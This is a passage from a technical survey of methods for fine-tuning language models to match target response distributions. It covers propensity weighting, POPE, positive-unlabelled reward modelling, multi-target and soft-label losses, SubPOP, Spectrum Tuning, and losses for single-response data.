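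Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, tested a softer version of this grouping. In their set-up, a service picks one of 1,000 short prompts to steer how a language model describes a film, then records how the user reacts. Ordinary inverse weighting treats each prompt separately, whereas their method gives partial credit to similar sentences, with a setting for how similar they have to be. Wide groups reduce variance by keeping the weights small, but add bias by mixing sentences that users may react to differently.

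On artificial data with 1,000 choices, the method did better with 500 records than the alternatives did with 8,000. In the film task, its improvement over descriptions written without a steering prompt was about five times the other methods' average. A trained network simulated the users' reactions in place of real users. The method chose prompts without fine-tuning the language model, so these results support grouping as a way to control variance but don't test it for fine-tuning.

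Practitioners who build recommender systems have been sceptical of inverse propensity weighting for a similar reason. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that the method has had little impact on deployed products. A system that recommends lists of items typically has far more than a million possible lists, and its logs contain almost none of them. Language models have far more possible outputs than that, so weighting is probably practical only after grouping has reduced them to a manageable number of answers.

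### Unknown propensities and hidden factors

When nobody recorded how a dataset was collected, a classifier can estimate the weights directly. *Meta-Q-Learning* (2019) explains how to do this by training a classifier to distinguish examples in the collected data from examples from the target population. With equal numbers of each, the odds that an example came from the target equal its weight. For the 50/30/20 target, C makes up 20% of the target sample and 5% of the collected one. A good classifier therefore gives a C response a 0.8 probability of coming from the target, so its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4, which matches the table. This method requires a sample from the target population. A developer who has one could also train the language model on it, and would use the classifier mainly to add a larger, biased dataset.

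Estimated propensities depend on which factors the estimate includes. Rosenbaum and Rubin's method requires that, among people with the same observed characteristics, who receives the treatment has nothing to do with how they would respond to it. For instruction data, the equivalent requirement is that no hidden factor influences both whether a response is collected and whether people approve of it.

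Suppose a fifth of users often talk about food. The model suggests cooking to 21% of them and to 1% of everyone else, or 5% of users overall. The food lovers accept the suggestion 90% of the time and the others 20% of the time. If everyone received the suggestion, 34% would accept it, but 79% of those who did receive it accept. Weighting all of their responses by 1/0.05 leaves that figure unchanged. With a record of each user's earlier conversations, the developer could instead weight the food lovers' responses by 1/0.21 and the others' by 1/0.01, and recover the correct 34%. Without that record, the developer could not detect the error from the data.

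*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows how much bias can remain after a reasonable adjustment. The study measured how faithful models' written reasoning is and tested the effect of looking only at problems the models solved correctly. Its propensity model predicted a correct answer from the number of reasoning steps. The weights were moderate, with a maximum of 3.83, and the effective sample size was 472. The true rate over all problems was 50.7%, and the weighted estimate was 56.4%. Weighting removed only 23% of the error, and a more flexible propensity model removed 34%. The researchers could measure the remaining error only because they had the full set of problems, which developers of instruction data seldom have.

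### Pluralistic Off-Policy Evaluation

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment*, use propensity weights to train a model for variety and approval at the same time. Their method, POPE, starts from logged responses with signals of approval such as upvotes. The reward for response $y$ is

$$r(x,y)=u(x,y)-\log p(y\mid x)$$

where $u$ is the utility, based on the votes, and $p$ is the model in training. The second term is larger for responses that the model rarely gives. Averaged over the model's own outputs, it equals their entropy. With $K$ logged responses to each of $n$ prompts, the estimated value of the model is

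$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{p(y_{ti}\mid x_t)}{\pi(y_{ti}\mid x_t)}\Big[u(x_t,y_{ti})-\log p(y_{ti}\mid x_t)\Big]$$

The bracket has one term for utility and one for diversity, and the two can be estimated separately. The numerator of the weight is the model's current probability, so it changes during training, whereas weighted fine-tuning uses a fixed target.

POPE nevertheless implies a target distribution. With exact probabilities, average utility plus entropy is highest when the distribution is proportional to $e^{u(x,y)}$. As with other exponential targets, invalid answers keep some probability. For example, if A, B and C each have a utility of 1 and D has a utility of 0, D gets 11%. The entropy is also calculated over exact wordings, so an answer that can be phrased in many ways gets more probability in total.

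According to its abstract, the paper proves a lower bound on the estimators' variance. Such a bound would limit how precise the estimates can be, but a developer needs an upper bound on how noisy they are. The theorem itself compares the estimated values from two ways of weighting a set of responses. The first multiplies the total reward by the product of all the responses' ratios, and the second multiplies each reward by its own response's ratio and adds the results. According to the theorem, the first value is at least as large as the second. If the responses are independent, the two are equal on average, because every other response's ratio averages 1. In a particular dataset, the first can be smaller. For example, two responses that each have a ratio of 0.5 and a reward of 1 give 0.5 by the first method and 1 by the second.

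Weighting each response separately is still sensible, because products of ratios vary enormously. In the worked example with an equal target, the effective sample size is about a third of the real one for single answers and would be about 1/287 of it for sets of five. POPE also replaces the probability of a response with a length-normalised score. This keeps the ratios within a usable range, but the scores do not add up to 1 over all responses, so the proof that inverse weighting is unbiased no longer applies.

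Huang and colleagues first tested POPE on 500 requests for descriptions. GPT-4o wrote five reference responses to each, in different styles such as academic, poetic and humorous. A reference counted as covered if one of the model's outputs had a similarity above 0.8 to it. POPE covered 55.1% of the references, compared with 50.3% for the original model, 46.9% for DPO and 44.9% for supervised fine-tuning. The gain over the original model is about a quarter of a reference per prompt, and it is a gain in variety of style. A second score, "distributional alignment", measures how evenly the outputs resemble the five references, so outputs that perfectly matched a 50/30/20 target would score lower than outputs split evenly. POPE scored 0.576 on this measure and the original model scored 0.569.

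The larger tests used Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of films, music, and video games. Helpfulness here means similarity to human replies with many upvotes, and relevance means similarity to the question. These are four of the twelve comparisons between an original model and the same model after POPE.

| Model and data | Helpfulness | Relevance | Distinct two-word sequences | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
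| Phi-3.5, films | 25.9 → 29.5 | 59.0 → 67.5 | 45.5 → 55.2 | 0.468 → 0.563 |
| Llama 3, films | 29.2 → 25.5 | 57.7 → 48.4 | 43.2 → 43.9 | 0.357 → 0.401 |
| Llama 3, Reddit | 23.8 → 23.2 | 55.6 → 58.3 | 35.4 → 36.6 | 0.417 → 0.851 |
| Qwen3, music | 32.5 → 34.2 | 58.9 → 60.9 | 26.8 → 32.0 | 0.425 → 0.418 |

Phi-3.5 improved on every measure. For Llama 3 on films, the estimated value rose while helpfulness and relevance fell, although the paper's text describes both falls as increases. For Qwen3 on music, the estimated value fell while helpfulness and relevance rose, which contradicts the paper's claim that POPE had the highest estimated value in every test on music and video games. POPE also trains the model to increase the estimated value, so a rise in it is weak evidence of better responses. In the paper's sample output, POPE's review of a SpongeBob box set calls a feature film an episode.

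People wrote the Amazon and Reddit texts, and nobody knows the probability that a given person would write a given text, so any propensity for them is an estimate. The experiments also do not separate the effect of the weighting from that of the diversity term. POPE's results make a case for rewarding variety along with approval, but they provide little evidence that propensity weighting itself can make a model match a chosen distribution.

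### Data with only accepted answers

Many logs record only which answers users accepted. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't may have liked it too. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning, because some examples are known to be positive and the rest could be positive or negative. Instruction datasets with one accepted answer per prompt are an extreme case.

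Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process*, explain the classic solution, which Elkan and Noto published in 2008. It assumes that every recorded answer is good and that each good answer has the same chance $c$ of being recorded. Then

$$P(\text{recorded}\mid y)=c\cdot P(\text{good}\mid y)$$

A classifier learns to predict which answers were recorded. Dividing its output by $c$, the probability that a good answer was recorded, gives the probability that an answer is good. The classifier's average output on held-out recorded answers estimates $c$. If $c$ is 0.5 and the classifier outputs 0.3 for an answer, that answer has a 60% chance of being good.

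The method's weakness is that it uses the same constant $c$ for every answer. Suppose people enjoy hiking and an evening of cooking equally often, 60% of the time, but record half of the good hikes and only a tenth of the good evenings of cooking. The classifier outputs 0.3 for hiking and 0.06 for cooking. Dividing both by $c = 0.5$ gives the correct 60% for hiking but only 12% for cooking, so the method repeats the bias that propensity weighting is meant to correct.

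Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, let the recording rate vary. In their example, users often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from casual conversation. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to predict whether the user liked a response, $a(y)$, and another to predict whether a user who liked it would copy it, $b(y)$. A response that nobody copied was still liked with probability

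$$P(\text{liked}\mid\text{not copied})=\frac{a(1-b)}{1-ab}$$

With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.5$, this probability is 43%. In casual conversation, where $b$ might be 0.05, it is 59%, which is close to $a$, so not finding a copy is almost no evidence against the response. Training alternates between computing these probabilities and using them as soft labels for both networks.

To test the method, the researchers took three datasets with explicit ratings and hid most of the ratings by simulating which responses users would copy. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

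| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every uncopied response as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Propensity weighting alone | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| NNPU, a standard positive-unlabelled method | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Propensity weighting alone did worse than no correction on HelpSteer, because it still counted uncopied responses as disliked. Holding the copying rate constant in ImplicitRM reduced its score on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.787 to 0.646, and ignoring the liked but uncopied responses reduced it to 0.685. ImplicitRM's advantage over the simplest method was largest when users rarely copied the responses they liked. On UltraFeedback, it was about 0.65 when users copied a tenth of those responses and 0.10 when they copied nine-tenths.

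Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but the copying data alone isn't enough to tell whether they are. If 30% of users copy a response, it could be that 60% like it and half of those copy it, or that half like it and 60% of those copy it. Swapping the two networks therefore doesn't change how well they fit the data. Shajarisales and colleagues prove that another constraint is needed, and propose assuming that the chance of being recorded varies more smoothly from example to example than quality does. A developer could instead ask people to rate a few hundred randomly chosen uncopied responses and use those ratings to check both networks.

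Positive-unlabelled learning estimates only whether an answer is acceptable. The developer still has to choose a target probability for each answer available for training and divide it by the answer's propensity, which is the probability that it was collected.

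## Fine-tuning on several responses per instruction

When a prompt has several valid responses, each with a target probability, a developer can weight the usual fine-tuning loss on each response by its target probability. In principle, this teaches the model the whole distribution. The experimental evidence for this is strong for listed options and single words, but much weaker for longer text.

### The multi-target loss

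For a prompt $x$, a target distribution $q$ and a model $p$, the loss is

$$L(x)=-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)$$

Writing $\log p$ as $\log q-\log(q/p)$ splits it into two parts:

$$L(x)=-\sum_y q\log q+\sum_y q\log\frac{q}{p}=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Only the forward KL divergence depends on the model, so the loss is lowest when $p=q$.

The target for the weekend prompt is 50% A (hike), 30% B (museum) and 20% C (cook for friends). A model that matches it has a loss of 1.03 nats (natural-logarithm units). A model that gives A 98% and B and C 1% each has a loss of 2.31 nats, of which 1.28 is divergence from the target.

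Many projects collect several answers and then train only on the most common one, the majority label. The loss is then $-\log p(A)$, which is 0.69 for the matching model and 0.02 for the collapsed one, so the collapsed model now has the lower loss. Starting from the collapsed model, a multi-target step lowers A's score in proportion to 0.48 and raises B's and C's in proportion to 0.29 and 0.19, whereas a majority-label step raises A's score a little further and lowers the other two.

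### Soft labels, separate examples and weights

A developer can put the same target, such as probabilities of 0.5 for response A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, into the training data in several forms. Soft labels attach these probabilities to a single copy of the prompt. Separate examples pair the prompt with one response at a time, 50 times with A, 30 with B and 20 with C. Weighted examples include each response once and multiply its loss by its probability, or by a propensity weight if the responses were collected at uneven rates. The loss is a weighted sum of single-response losses, so the forms have the same average gradient if each prompt has the same total weight.

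That condition is easy to break. If each response is a separate training example, a prompt with 100 responses counts ten times as much as a prompt with 10, unless the developer divides each example's weight by the number of responses to its prompt.

Training on separate examples is also noisier than training on a soft label. A random batch of four examples contains no C 41% of the time, and the update then lowers C's score. This noise averages out over many small steps. A soft label gives the full target at every step, but it takes little compute only when each answer is a single token, such as an option letter, because the network then computes all the probabilities at once. For longer answers, the program has to compute each response's probability separately.

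Recording several responses under the same prompt also keeps memorisation from reducing the network's output to a single answer. A network that memorises a prompt with one recorded answer gives that answer every time. If the prompt is recorded 50 times with answer A, 30 times with B and 20 times with C, the prompt doesn't determine which answer follows, so a network that memorises the data perfectly still gives A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. This protection disappears if the developer rewords the prompt for every response, because each wording then has only one recorded answer.

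### How response length disturbs the target

Some training code divides a response's summed loss by its number of tokens, which gives a response of $T$ tokens a weight of $1/T$. If the hike responses have 10 tokens, the museum responses 20 and the cooking responses 40, these weights change the 50/30/20 target to about 71/21/7. Averaging over all the tokens in a large batch causes little distortion, because every response in the batch has the same divisor. With one response per batch, averaging over the batch is the same as averaging within the response.

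When responses are long, the choice between answers also makes up only a small part of the loss. Suppose the valid answers are "Go for a hike", "Go to a museum" and "Cook for friends", and each word is a token. The first token should be "Go" with probability 0.8 and "Cook" with probability 0.2. After "Go", the next should be "for" with probability 0.625 and "to" with probability 0.375. The first choice contributes 0.50 nats to the loss and the second 0.53, for a total of 1.03. If each answer were a paragraph whose wording added another 40 nats, the choice of activity would be about 2.5% of the loss. The total loss could then fall steadily while the model's probabilities for the activities became less accurate, so a developer should track those probabilities separately.

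*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) builds a tree of this kind for short answers and multiplies the loss on the first token by 5, 10 or 20. The extra weight helps when the first token separates the answers, but it would not help separate hikes from museums in the example above. As printed, Jo's formula also gives every branch equal weight, however rarely people take it. The right probabilities still minimize this loss, but when a model can't fit everything, the loss will favor rare branches more than the multi-target loss would.

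### Survey answers by subgroup

Surveys can supply soft labels because polling organisations publish how many people chose each option. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubPOP, a survey dataset of 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a subgroup and its answer distribution. The 22 subgroups include Southerners, Republicans and people with incomes below $30,000. The prompt states the subgroup and lists the options, and the loss is the forward KL divergence between the subgroup's answers and the model's probabilities for the option letters.

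The training questions came from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The researchers tested on OpinionQA, about 500 contentious questions from other rounds of the same panel, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. They measured error by Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves along the scale of options. Mistaking "very likely" for "somewhat likely" therefore counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for "very unlikely".

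Their comparison of training targets for Llama 2 7B is the most direct test of the multi-target loss. Lower is better.

| Training target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| No training, subgroup named in the prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Majority label | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 separate examples per distribution | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 separate examples per distribution | 0.107 | 0.123 |
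| Soft labels | 0.106 | 0.121 |

For scale, a uniform guess scores 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, and resampling the human respondents gives about 0.03 on both. Majority labels achieved only 15% of the soft labels' improvement on OpinionQA and 33% on the General Social Survey. Separate examples came close to soft labels, as the algebra predicts. Suh and colleagues say the remaining gap is larger than the rounding error from using 50 or 100 copies, but it is smaller than their own figures for that error (0.01 and 0.005). The practical advantage of soft labels here is that they need 50 to 100 times fewer examples.

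The other three models improved as well. In the paper's main results, the error on OpinionQA fell by 32% to 40% relative to each model's best prompt, though the paper's summary says up to 46%. The best model, Llama 3 70B, had an error of 0.094, still three times the human figure.

The improvement carried over to subgroups outside the training data. On average, training closed 47% of the gap between prompting and the human figure for the 22 training subgroups, and 43% for others, such as age groups. To check that the model was using the subgroup label and not just moving toward the average American, Suh and colleagues compared its predictions for one group with another group's real answers. People's answers differ more when their education levels are further apart. The trained model reproduced this pattern across six levels after training on two of them, and the untrained model did not.

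Starting from a chat model was harder. Before training, the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.308 on OpinionQA, far worse than a uniform guess, because it put most of its probability on one letter. Training on soft labels lowered the score to 0.109, almost level with the base model. On the General Social Survey, the chat model reached only 0.148, compared with 0.121 for the base model.

Results kept improving with more data, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the dataset gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on all of it, and the researchers estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07.

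### Many continuations of the same sentence

Unlike a survey answer, the next word of a sentence could be almost any word. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) used the Provo Corpus, in which about 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 short passages. They trained GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, on soft labels over whole words, multiplying token probabilities to get each word's probability. They trained an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on a separate example for each person's guess. For each context in passages kept out of training, they sampled 40 words from each model and computed the total variation distance from the human guesses.

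| Training target | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The word that actually came next | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| Most common human guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All human guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Half of the people compared with the other half | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on the single original word had almost no effect, so familiarity with the passages can't explain the gains from training on guesses. Training on the most common guess worked much better here than training on majority labels did in SubPOP, perhaps because many contexts have one dominant continuation. Groot and colleagues found that the gains from this method were concentrated in those contexts. Training on all the guesses clearly improved Mistral further but hardly changed the results for GPT-2. The last row compares two groups of about 20 people, which differ more by chance than groups of 40 would,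 so it isn't a strict limit.

GPT-2 gained about as much from 16 guesses per context as from 32 or 40. This could lower annotation costs, but 16 guesses are enough only because the model combines what it learns from about 1,900 training contexts.

Mistral also got much worse at questions with one right answer. Groot and colleagues rewrote 55 factual questions as sentences to complete, such as one about the first country to invade Poland in the Second World War. Mistral's samples matched the reference 59% of the time before training and 13% after training on all the guesses. Training on the original words alone reduced the match rate to 23%, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning on the passages at all. The remaining ten points may come from learning to vary its answers. The researchers call the result preliminary, and their prompts for these sentences asked for "one plausible next word",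 as the training prompts did. Including factual prompts with a single target in the training set might avoid the problem, but they did not test this.

### Choosing a category before writing

When responses are long, the model can make its choice of answer explicit. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, have the model produce a "steering token" that stands for a category, such as male or female, before the response. They worked with 39 occupations in the United Kingdom and the United States, and their targets were either the real gender split in each occupation or an even split by gender, race or sentiment.

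The training has three parts.

1. For each occupation, build 100 responses whose categories follow the target. With a target of 99% male, 99 are male and one is female.
2. Apply a forward KL loss to the probabilities of the steering tokens immediately after the prompt. This is the multi-target loss with soft labels, since each category is one token.
3. Add a loss called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which compares a response's probability with its probability under the original model. It rewards increases for accepted responses and penalises them for rejected ones.

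To generate a response, the program samples a steering token and lets the model continue from it.

KTO is meant to make the text agree with the token. But as the paper describes the data, a rejected example is another category's token followed by text that fits that category, so the loss penalises text that agrees with its token. Penalising mismatched pairs would have taught agreement more directly. This may be why removing KTO sometimes helped. For Qwen2.5 7B, removing it lowered the error on even sentiment from 0.11 to 0.09, but raised the error on real US gender splits from 0.09 to 0.28.

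The study also tests ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 responses, because this is the multi-target loss with each response treated as a separate example. The error is the absolute difference between each category's target share and its observed share over 100 runs, averaged across categories. For gender, this equals the total variation distance. The table gives the average error over six targets.

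| Model | No training | Ordinary fine-tuning | KL and KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.238 | 0.102 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.222 | 0.131 | 0.116 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.280 | 0.142 | 0.103 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. When the target was an even gender split, ordinary fine-tuning and the new method each did better on four of the eight tests. The new method did better on seven of the eight tests with real gender splits, which are harder because the target differs by occupation. For example, 21% of American software developers are women, but in one comparison the share of women in the model's responses fell from 8% before training to 2% after ordinary fine-tuning, even though the training responses followed the real split. The difference between the methods may arise because the new method's KL loss supplies the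 whole split with every prompt, while an ordinary training example supplies only one draw from it.

DPO, trained on pairs of accepted and rejected responses from the same data, scored 0.500 on every target that split genders evenly. It could only get this score by always giving the same gender for a given occupation.

Jiang and colleagues also trained on British occupations and tested on American ones, most of which were new to the models. With real splits, the errors were 0.08 to 0.10 for the new method and 0.11 to 0.19 for ordinary fine-tuning. With even splits, ordinary fine-tuning was better for both Llama models.

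Training reportedly had little effect on general ability, but part of the evidence is weak. Qwen2.5 7B scored about 27% on MMLU before and after training, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its score had little room to fall, so this result cannot show whether training did any harm.

### Spectrum Tuning

The methods above train on one answer at a time. Spectrum Tuning puts many answers from the same source into one training sequence, so that the model also learns to adjust its probabilities when it sees examples. For this method, Sorensen and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Some tasks contain one person's survey answers or chatbot ratings. Others contain interchangeable texts, such as haikus, or draws from a random process, such as flips of a biased coin.

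Each sequence starts with a description of the task. Then come examples in random order, each with an output and, where the task needs one, an input such as a survey question. The loss covers only the outputs and the marker that ends each one. In a fifth of the sequences the program omits the description, and it also skips the loss on the first output, since nothing yet indicates what the task is. Training passes over the data once, to avoid memorisation. With description $z$, inputs $x_k$ and outputs $y_k$, the loss is

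$$-\sum_k \log p(y_k\mid z, x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{k-1},y_{k-1},x_k)$$

For the first output, the model has only the description and the input. Across many sequences, it does best by giving each answer that fits a probability proportional to how often that answer appears. For later outputs, the best prediction combines this starting distribution with the examples so far.

Suppose each sequence contains weekend plans from one town, and the average over towns is 50% A, 30% B (museum visits) and 20% C (evenings of cooking). Before any examples, the best prediction is this average. If the variation between towns makes the average worth ten observed answers, it counts as 5 As, 3 Bs and 2 Cs. After a town's first four answers, three museum visits and one evening of cooking, the counts are 5, 6 and 3, and the prediction becomes 36/43/21. If all towns were alike, the model would learn to ignore the examples.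 Shuffling the examples helps because it teaches the model that their order carries no information.

The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on tasks from sources that were not in the training data. The table shows averages over the three models. Losses are relative to Spectrum Tuning's, so figures above 1 are worse than Spectrum Tuning. "Divergence" is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from a target distribution, which is 0 for a perfect match. The last two columns give the number of distinct valid outputs among 100 samples.

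| Version | Loss, multiple choice | Loss, free text | Divergence | Distinct valid, description only | Distinct valid, description and 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 2.62 | 1.30 | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Loss on the first output only | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.067 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
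| Loss on the last output only | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.103 | 17.1 | 39.6 |

**Steerability.** The first two columns measure how well a model predicts new outputs after seeing examples from the same source. On multiple-choice tasks, Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than the pretrained model in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Its accuracy mostly tied, rising in three comparisons and falling in two, so training improved the probabilities more than the top choice. On free text, it tied in 28 of 33 comparisons, won four and lost one. The gains over instruction-tuned models are much larger because ordinary post-training had made the models worse at predicting these outputs. Across the whole collection, instruction tuning reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, while on standard benchmarks with the same layout it usually helped or made no difference.

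To measure coverage, the researchers wrote 22 tasks with many valid outputs that a program can check. Given only a task description, instruction-tuned models produced mostly valid outputs but repeated themselves, and fewer than 20% of pretrained models' outputs were valid. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning produced over 60% valid outputs, about half of them distinct. The result held over a range of temperatures. Outputs counted as distinct if their text differed at all, so a new wording counted the same as a new idea.

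Human annotators judged Gemma's responses to two sets of 100 open-ended chat prompts, and a separate classifier detected duplicates. On one set, NoveltyBench-Curated, Spectrum Tuning gave more distinct valid responses than either baseline. On the other, from the *Artificial Hivemind* project, it did no better than the pretrained model. Many prompts in that set had precise requirements, such as a length of five words, which the Spectrum-tuned model often failed to meet.

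**Calibration and matching frequencies.** A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Spectrum Tuning had the best calibration in 9 of 15 comparisons. On individual World Values Survey answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.006 for Gemma with Spectrum Tuning, 0.015 for the pretrained model and 0.223 for the instruction-tuned one. On opinions from a British deliberation study, the pretrained model had a smaller gap than the Spectrum-Tuned one (0.069 compared with 0.116). On seven datasets with known answer frequencies, Spectrum Tuning matched those frequencies more closely than the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one.

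The last two rows of the table compare computing the loss on every output with computing it on the first output only. With the loss on the first output only, the model matched frequencies and covered valid outputs from a description equally well, but it did worse when the prompt contained examples. Training on many outputs in one context therefore teaches a model to use examples, but training on the first output after each description, over many tasks, is enough to teach it the distribution of valid outputs. A developer who wants varied answers to ordinary prompts could probably train without long sequences of outputs.

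The choice of data also mattered. Training on 3,900 Spectrum Suite sequences gave a lower divergence (0.086) and more distinct valid outputs from a description (21.8) than training in the same format on 3,900 sequences from single-answer benchmarks (0.111 and 12.7).

Spectrum Tuning does not produce a good chat assistant. After Spectrum Tuning, Gemma followed 41% of the checkable instructions in IFEval, compared with 44% for its pretrained version and 81% for its instruction-tuned version. Starting from the instruction-tuned weights gave the same average divergence as starting from the pretrained weights (0.069) and almost as many distinct outputs (33.4). It may therefore be possible to combine chat ability with varied outputs, but the researchers did not report whether the resulting model kept its chat ability. They also warn that the trained models try to follow any description, including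 harmful ones.

### From multiple choice to free text

Jo trained a small chat model, Llama 3.2 1B, on both kinds of answer. For OpinionQA's listed options, training reduced the average Wasserstein distance on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. The best single temperature reduced it only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question gave 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers in advance. Training on one topic also brought the model closer to people's answers on almost every other topic, especially when the topics were related, as with politics and trust in institutions.

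Jo tested free-text answers with questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, each answered by 100 people. Jo trained a model on a tenth of the 8,714 questions, sampled 100 short answers to each new question and grouped them by meaning. The average total variation distance from the human answers fell from 0.74 to 0.67. After training, none of the model's answers matched any human answer for a fifth of the new questions, down from 30%. The model had to find the answers as well as their frequencies, which is harder than dividing probability among listed options. The model was also much smaller than most of those in the other studies.

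Jo sampled 100 responses to each of eight unrelated prompts, including ones about the model's views on the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no difference in the prose after the model was trained on option letters from OpinionQA. This was an informal reading of one small model's outputs, but it provides no evidence that a model that has learned how often people choose "A. Very likely" will express that view equally often in a conversation.

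Training on short free-text answers made longer ones worse. After the *Family Feud* training, about a third of the model's stories broke off early, and its jokes stopped before the punchline, although their openings were more varied. This is probably because every training answer was a few tokens long, so the model also learned to stop early. MMLU scores fell after training on OpinionQA and rose after training on *Family Feud*, and Jo could not establish why.

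Jiang and colleagues' story experiment is the closest test of whether long responses can match chosen frequencies. They trained models to write "day in the life" stories about people in each occupation, and another model classified the stories. Sentiment became more even, with the error for Llama 3.1 8B falling from 0.35 to 0.22. Gender balance barely changed, and with an even target for British occupations, the same model's gender error was 0.36 both before and after training. A steering token controlled short answers about gender almost perfectly but did not control the gender of a character in a story.

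Spectrum Tuning's training data includes free text, and its gains in distinct valid outputs suggest that coverage can improve there. But its tests of matching frequencies all used two to seven listed answers, and none of these five studies measured whether paragraph-length advice makes each suggestion as often as people do. For the weekend prompt, it is safer to train on full responses to naturally worded requests, because the evidence does not support expecting the 50/30/20 split to carry over from training on option letters.

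## Fine-tuning when only one response per instruction was recorded

Developers often have one response per prompt and no budget to collect more. If the only recorded answer to the weekend prompt is B (visit a museum), the example doesn't show that A (go for a hike) and C (cook for friends) are also valid, or that D (last Tuesday's lecture) isn't. A new loss function can't supply this information, but it can preserve some of the probability that the model already gives to other answers, or spread probability according to an assumption.

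### Dividing probability between the recorded token and the rest

Xie and colleagues describe losses of this kind by the target they set for the next token:

$$Q=\gamma\,\delta_y+(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\pi$$

Here $\delta_y$ is the one-hot target for the recorded token $y$, $\gamma$ is the weight on that target, and $\tilde\pi$ is the distribution that receives the remaining weight. The table applies this formula to a model that currently gives the single-token answers A, B and C probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. B is the recorded answer.

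| Loss | $\gamma$ | Source of the rest | Target for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | none | 0, 1, 0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.9 | every token in the vocabulary equally | about 0, 0.9, 0 |
| Penalty for leaving the base model | 0.5 | the model before fine-tuning | 0.40, 0.575, 0.025 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) | 0.15 | the model at the current step | 0.68, 0.28, 0.04 |
| Target-SFT, with a teacher at 40/40/20 | 0.15 | a blend of the current model and the teacher | 0.53, 0.38, 0.09 |

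Label smoothing treats all tokens as equally good alternatives. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the hike gets a probability of one in a million, the same as any nonsense token. The penalty for leaving the base model takes its alternatives from a fixed source, so its target for B stays at 57.5% throughout training. DFT's target changes with the model. Once B's probability reaches 28%, DFT's target for B is 48%, and it keeps rising toward 100%, so a target computed at one step doesn't always show where training will end.

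Xie and colleagues' method, Target-SFT, takes alternatives from a second model, the teacher. It had the highest average accuracy in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tested, which covered mathematics and medicine. They did not measure how varied the responses were, and the teachers were instruction-tuned models, which may have lost variety themselves.

### Preserving the ratios between alternatives

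Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) observe in *LP-SFT* that a language model often divides its probability for the next token almost equally among a few options. In one maths solution, a model gave "divide", "let" and "we" a probability of a third each as the next word after "Now". Ordinary fine-tuning on a solution that continues with "divide" makes the other two less likely. Local-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning (LP-SFT) is designed to stop such alternatives from disappearing.

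1. Before training, run the base model over the dataset and store its ten most probable tokens at each position.
2. Remove the recorded token from the ten. In the weekend example this leaves A at 80% and C at 5%.
3. Rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, giving 94% and 6%. Do the same with the current model's probabilities for these tokens.
4. Add the forward KL divergence between the two rescaled distributions to the ordinary loss.

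If $\hat b$ is the rescaled base distribution and $\hat p$ the rescaled current one, the loss at each position is

$$-\log p(y)+\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat b\,\|\,\hat p)$$

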